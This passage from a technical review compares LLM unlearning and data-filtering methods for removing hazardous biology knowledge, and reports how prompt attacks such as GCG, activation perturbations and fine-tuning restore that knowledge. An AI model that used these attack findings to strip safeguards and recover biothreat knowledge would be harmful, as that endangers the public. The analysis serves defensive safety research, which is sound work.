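Here $\omega$ is a small change to the weights, $\rho$ is its largest permitted length, and the full loss also includes a retain term. The inner step looks for the change that would restore the most knowledge, as an attacker's retraining might. The survey describes the problem with ordinary NPO unlearning as a sharp minimum. NPO finds weights where the forget loss is low, but a small step in some directions raises it again. SAM looks for weights where the loss stays low even after small changes. It uses a linear approximation to compute the worst change directly, so it doesn't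 need LAT's repeated search.

SAM made NPO, RMU and a form of gradient ascent more resistant to relearning on WMDP, but RMU with SAM remained less resistant than NPO with SAM. The paper suggests that this is because RMU updates only part of the model, while an attacker can retrain all of it. RMU-LAT also updates only part of the model.

NPO with SAM also retained its unlearning better than plain NPO after retraining on 60 samples of text unrelated to the unlearned subject, such as news articles, school mathematics or film reviews. This matters for developers who release a model's weights, because a customer may restore the unlearned knowledge by accident while adapting the model to an ordinary task. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained their models only on the unwanted text, so they didn't measure whether LAT helps in this case.

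## Independent tests of the methods alone and combined

Two larger studies from 2025 tested a representation-control loss with and without LAT, and neither found the clear gain that Sheshadri and colleagues had reported for RMU-LAT. Che and colleagues found that RMU with LAT left a model with more hazardous knowledge than RMU alone. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that RR did about equally well overall with and without LAT.

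Both studies are independent of the team that invented RR, but not of the people who developed LAT. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote both LAT papers, also co-wrote these two studies and ran the RR and LAT experiments in *Deep Ignorance*. Any bias would probably favour LAT, which makes its weak results here more believable.

### Eight unlearning methods on Llama-3

Che's group trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget hazardous biology. They used RR, RMU, RMU+LAT (their name for RMU-LAT) and five other methods:

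- GradDiff (gradient difference) raises the prediction loss on unwanted text and lowers it on harmless text.
- RepNoise (representation noising) makes the activations on unwanted text resemble random noise.
- ELM (erasure of language memory) trains the model to write as if it didn't know the subject.
- PB&J (PullBack & proJect) removes the parts of the activations that matter most for the unwanted text and least for other text.
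- TAR (tamper attack resistance) simulates a short retraining attack at every step and trains the model to withstand it.

Each method used 1,600 excerpts from the biology papers that accompany WMDP and up to 1,600 from Wikipedia. For each method, the team saved eight checkpoints, or copies of the model, at evenly spaced points in training. A TAR model that the method's inventors had released brought the total to 65 models.

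The team then attacked all of them in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and these included GCG, AutoPrompt, an adapted version of PAIR and a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its embeddings or hidden activations, pruning its weights, or fine-tuning it on harmless or biological text. Each attack had to work on any question, because an attack tailored to one question could force the model to give the right letter whether or not it knew the answer.

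### The unlearning score

A model can forget a subject by becoming useless, so the team combined forgetting and general ability in one number:

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}$$

Here $W$ is the unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, and $U$ is its general ability. $W_0$ and $U_0$ are the same measures for the original model. MT-Bench, rescaled from 0 to 1, makes up half of $U$ because it is the only one of the three ability tests that measures fluency. MMLU and AGIEval make up a quarter each. A score of 1 means the unlearned model fell to chance on WMDP-Bio and lost no general ability. The original model scores 0 by definition.

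RR, for example, cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, and $U$ fell from about 0.65 to 0.64. Its score is therefore $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96$.

The next table gives the results for all eight methods, with WMDP-Bio and MMLU as percentages. "Prompt" and "tampering" are the WMDP-Bio scores after the most effective attack of each type.

| Method | WMDP-Bio | Prompt | Tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
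|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 59 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 63 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 59 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 | 52 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

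Each row describes a single checkpoint, the one with the highest unlearning score out of the eight for that method.

### RMU with and without LAT

RMU+LAT scored lower than RMU because it removed less knowledge. WMDP-Bio accuracy fell by 38 points with LAT and by 44 without it. General ability fell slightly less with LAT, by 0.05 instead of 0.06, but this made up for only a small part of the difference in score.

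The attacks restored almost the same amount of accuracy in both models. The best tampering attack raised accuracy by 31 points for RMU and 32 for RMU+LAT, and the best prompt attack raised it by 8 and 7 points. The RMU+LAT model was more accurate after the attacks mainly because it started with higher accuracy.

In the first RMU-LAT experiment, LAT instead lowered the scores before retraining, and the models with and without it again regained about the same number of points. Both experiments suggest that LAT affects how much knowledge a training run removes but has little effect on how easily an attacker can restore it.

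Plain RMU regained a smaller share of its lost points than RMU+LAT did (70% against 84%), so it did better here on the measure on which LAT had done better in the first experiment.

It is unclear why RMU+LAT removed less. The team lists the same layers, target length, retain weight, learning rate and batch size for both methods, but doesn't list any settings specific to LAT, such as the perturbation bound. An adversary that works against the unlearning loss makes each step harder, so the model may have unlearned less from the same number of training texts. Longer training might have closed the gap.

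The results also don't show whether RMU+LAT could have reached 26%, or how much ability it would have lost, because the table includes only the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score. That score gives equal weight to hazardous knowledge removed and ability lost, so a later checkpoint that removed six more points of knowledge but lost seven more points of ability would have scored lower and been left out.

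The gap could also be due to chance, since each method was trained only once. In the first experiment, the standard errors over three runs imply a standard deviation between runs of about 4.7 points for RMU's biology score and 1.4 for RMU-LAT's. If Llama-3 varies as much as Zephyr did, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 4.9 points, so a gap of 6 points would not be unusual.

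### How much the attacks restored

RR had the highest unlearning score and almost the best resistance to prompts. Prompting raised its WMDP-Bio accuracy by only 2 points, but tampering raised it by 40, to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. RMU had a lower unlearning score, but its accuracy after tampering was 57%, the lowest of any model that could still write fluently. The unlearning score is measured without attacks, so a high score doesn't predict resistance to tampering.

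Part of RR's weakness may come from training it with LoRA adapters. The team also used adapters for ELM and GradDiff, but changed the model's own weights for the other methods. The three models with adapters had the three highest scores after tampering. This is only weak evidence, because the methods also differ in many other ways.

Fine-tuning was the most effective way to restore the knowledge. For six of the eight methods, a single update to the weights raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points. Only the TAR model resisted fine-tuning, but it scored 0.12 on MT-Bench and could barely write a coherent answer. TAR's adversary changes the model's weights, unlike LAT's. The result fits the idea that training against weight changes protects better, but a badly damaged model may also be slow to recover any ability.

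The tampering results matter even for a company that never releases its weights, because a tester can use fine-tuning to make a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might extract. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks restored at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

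That estimate applies to WMDP-Bio and may not extend to other tests of dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio scores correlated at only 0.64 with results on AISI's own biology test. After allowing for this correlation, the team found that success in restoring WMDP-Bio knowledge was mostly a weak predictor of performance on AISI's test.

### Models trained without the hazardous text

O'Brien's group tried to keep knowledge out of a model, whereas the methods so far all try to remove it from a finished one. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on the same text after filtering out documents related to biological threats. They then compared filtering with RR, which they call circuit breaking (CB), and with CB+LAT.

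The filter looked for 6,178 technical terms taken from the WMDP biology papers. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. A lighter version used the same rule for the main data. For a final stage of higher-quality text, it sent the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

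For CB, the team placed LoRA adapters at layers 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of the 32-layer model. For CB+LAT, they also placed adversaries at those six layers and ran four search steps before each weight update. The models had no chat training, so they neither follow instructions nor refuse requests. The team therefore tested the models' knowledge and did not test jailbreaks.

They also found a flaw in WMDP-Bio. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Three other language models, shown only the answer options, all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. The team removed those questions and used the remaining 868 as a stricter multiple-choice test. They also made a "cloze" version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side. The model assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the most probable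 one counts as its choice.

Because of this flaw, the score gains on Llama-3 may overstate how much knowledge the attacks restored. An attack could raise the score of a model with no knowledge of biology from 26% to 46% just by teaching it to pick the longest answer. After tampering, the models trained with RMU and RMU+LAT scored 57% and 64%, gains of 31 and 32 points. Both scores are above 46%, so the attacks probably restored some knowledge.

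### CB and CB+LAT before any attack

EleutherAI, which trained the models, reports their scores before any attack in the model card *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The table shows these scores as percentages. "Ability" is the average of MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (physical common sense) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). Random guessing scores 25% on both hazardous-knowledge tests.

| Training data | Added training | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | HellaSwag | Ability |
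|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 55.8 | 56.1 |
| Unfiltered | CB | 29.5 | 29.1 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 54.1 |
| Unfiltered | CB+LAT | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Strict filter | None | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 55.5 |
| Strict filter | CB | 25.0 | 26.1 | 39.5 | 48.0 | 52.6 |
| Strict filter | CB+LAT | 27.8 | 24.0 | 42.1 | 56.2 | 56.6 |
| Lighter filter | None | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 55.8 | 57.9 |
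| Lighter filter | CB | 25.5 | 26.8 | 41.5 | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| Lighter filter | CB+LAT | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 55.8 | 58.0 |

On the unfiltered model, CB+LAT removed more hazardous knowledge than CB. Its cloze score was 4.7 points lower, about 2.4 standard errors if the limited number of questions is the only source of error. Its multiple-choice score was 2.1 points lower, about one standard error.

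The filtered models did not show this advantage. Their cloze scores were near chance with either method. On multiple choice, CB alone brought both filtered models to about 25%, while CB+LAT left them at 27.8% and 30.0%. The team's description of the two methods as comparable overall therefore seems fair.

LAT's more consistent benefit was to general ability. In all three pairs, HellaSwag scores were 1.4 to 8.2 points higher with CB+LAT than with CB. HellaSwag was also the benchmark on which Llama-3's and Mistral's scores fell the most in the first tests of RR, so LAT may reduce a known side effect. The differences in average ability are less reliable because LAMBADA scores varied widely even between models with no safety training. The model card reports only one model for each combination, so none of these comparisons accounts for variation between training runs.

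One possible explanation is that the adversary counteracts the rerouting loss, so training changes the model less. That would also fit the results on Llama-3, where RMU+LAT reduced the model's ability slightly less than RMU did and removed less knowledge. It doesn't explain why CB+LAT removed more knowledge from the unfiltered model while preserving more ability.

### Prompts and perturbed activations

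O'Brien and colleagues used two prompt attacks. A few-shot attack put 16 solved questions in front of the real one. A version of GCG searched for a single string of tokens that would raise accuracy on every question. The team reports that CB+LAT tended to resist some of these attacks better than CB did, as LAT's inventors would expect.

Filtering and CB had different strengths. Filtered models did better under GCG on average, whereas both CB versions did better under the few-shot attack.

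The team also attacked the models' activations directly, with perturbations at several layers that had to work on all the questions. CB+LAT resisted this attack best on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did best on the cloze test. CB+LAT had an advantage because it had been trained against similar attacks.

The attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test, although those models had been trained on very little of the relevant biology. The team suspects the attack taught them general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. That explanation fits the attack's failure on the cloze test, where such tricks don't help.

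### Fine-tuning on hazardous and harmless text

The methods differed most under fine-tuning. O'Brien's group retrained the models on text about the unwanted subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than in any earlier study they knew of. The filtered models resisted the retraining throughout. The group estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the methods applied to finished models, including CB and CB+LAT.

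The team also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contains little about biological threats. CB and CB+LAT both quickly lost their effect, while the filtered models' hazardous knowledge stayed the same. The first RMU-LAT experiment did not include retraining on harmless text, and this evidence suggests that LAT doesn't protect against it.

A likely reason is that CB and CB+LAT leave much of the knowledge in the weights and only disrupt its use. Wikipedia text can't teach a model the missing virology, so if its score recovers after training on that text, the model must have either kept some of the knowledge or regained an ability to exploit the test. A filtered model has little knowledge to recover.

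O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that filtering is permanent. Someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can usually run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than compute, and note that the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. They also say that nobody understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to its effectiveness.

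Filtering also has to happen before pretraining. The team's pretraining runs cost $476,000 in total and produced models that perform well below the best of their size. A developer who starts from a model that someone else has trained can still use RR or LAT, but can't filter its original data.

### When the prompt contains the answer

A model that doesn't know a fact can still read it in its prompt, for example if it has a search tool. To test this, O'Brien's group took 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a difficult multiple-choice question about each. The models answered each question once without the abstract and once with it.

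The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but the filtered models with CB or CB+LAT did not, even though the abstract contained the answer. Filtering can only affect the model's memory, whereas CB changes the activations that harmful text produces, whether the text comes from memory or from the user.

With this protection, a legitimate user such as a vaccine researcher who pastes a virology paper into such a model would probably get poor answers too. The team points out that a company with private weights might prefer filtering alone, because it could then give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers.

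None of the models resisted an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract. Fine-tuning undid the CB training, and the abstract supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out. The team adds that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model's help, so a successful attack on this test doesn't necessarily mean the model would be dangerous.

### Filtering together with CB or CB+LAT

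Adding CB or CB+LAT to a filtered model made it more resistant to few-shot attacks and to perturbed activations. It may also have slightly improved resistance to fine-tuning, though the team is cautious about this. On the other tests, the combined models did about as well as models with only one defence.

The benefit of combining filtering with CB makes sense because they fail in different situations. Filtering holds up well under retraining, which weakens CB and CB+LAT. When the prompt supplies the answer, filtering fails but CB is strong. CB and LAT are more alike, since both act on the activations of a finished model that still holds the knowledge, and both failed under the same fine-tuning. Combining them may therefore add less than combining either with filtering.

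The results for filtering probably don't extend to jailbreaks that rely on a model's willingness to help. Other researchers had trained models on data with toxic and otherwise harmful text removed, and found that after safety training these models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's group tested one such family of models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suspect filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing insults or complying with harmful requests.

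### Why the results differ from the first experiment

The three experiments differed in the loss they combined with LAT and the model they used. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to RMU on Zephyr-7B, Che's group added it to RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and O'Brien's group added it to RR on a model with no chat training. RMU alone left more biology knowledge in Zephyr (31.9%) than in Llama-3 (26%), so LAT had more room to improve on Zephyr. That can explain why LAT didn't help on Llama-3, but not why the score on Llama-3 rose.

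The settings also differed, even between the two RMU experiments. The target length was 6.5 and the retain weight 1,200 on Zephyr, compared with 20 and 90 on Llama-3. A longer target and a much weaker retain loss make plain RMU more forceful, so adding an adversary may help less. Che and colleagues say they tuned each method's listed settings for steady progress and a high final score. They don't say how thoroughly they tuned the adversary, a step the LAT team had described as difficult.

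How each team chose its results also matters. Sheshadri's group averaged three training runs, whereas Che's group reported the best of eight checkpoints, using a score that includes general ability. Such a score would have penalised RMU-LAT's result on Zephyr, where it lost slightly more general ability than RMU.

Finally, the attacks differed in strength. The first experiment retrained the models on two examples at a time, while both newer studies included much more extensive retraining. A defence that slows a weak attack may make no difference to a strong one, because models that recover at different speeds reach about the same level once almost all the knowledge has returned.

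None of the three experiments tested the two methods combined against jailbreaks. The closest evidence comes from the adversarial version of Simko and colleagues' triplet loss, which had mixed results.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare four models: the original, one trained with the representation-control loss, one trained with LAT, and one trained with both. Neither of the 2025 unlearning comparisons included LAT without a representation-control loss, so they can show whether LAT adds anything to RMU or RR, but not whether the combination is better than LAT alone.

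The models should also receive equal computation. With four search steps, CB+LAT makes about five forward and backward passes over the harmful text for each weight update, compared with one for CB. A fair control would use the extra computation to train CB for longer or to search more widely over its settings.

Longer training can damage a model, so the methods should also be compared at equal loss of general ability. One way is to save many checkpoints for each method, plot hazardous knowledge against general ability, and compare the curves where ability is equal. Che's group has released the 64 models it trained, including eight checkpoints each for RMU and RMU+LAT, so another team could draw these curves without training any models.

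Each method also needs many more training runs. If scores vary as much as they did in the first experiment, each method would need about 20 runs for the 7.3-point difference in relearned biology scores to reach two standard errors. Testing every model on the same retraining examples would probably reduce that number.

Tuning is the hardest part of the comparison to equalise. LAT adds a bound, a step size, a number of steps and a choice of layers, so the same number of trial runs covers its settings less thoroughly. Researchers could give each method the same tuning budget, report how they used it, and choose settings with one group of attacks before measuring final results with another. The final group should include attacks unlike LAT's adversary, such as new prompts and fine-tuning on harmless text. The results should give raw scores before and after each attack, because the share of lost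 performance regained can rank the methods in the opposite order, as it did for RMU and RMU+LAT.

Such a test would take little compute for jailbreaks. RR took 20 minutes on one A100 for Llama-3-8B, so 20 runs would take about 7 hours. If adding an adversary made each run five times as long, 20 runs of the combination would take about 33 hours. Tuning and attacking the models would take more time.
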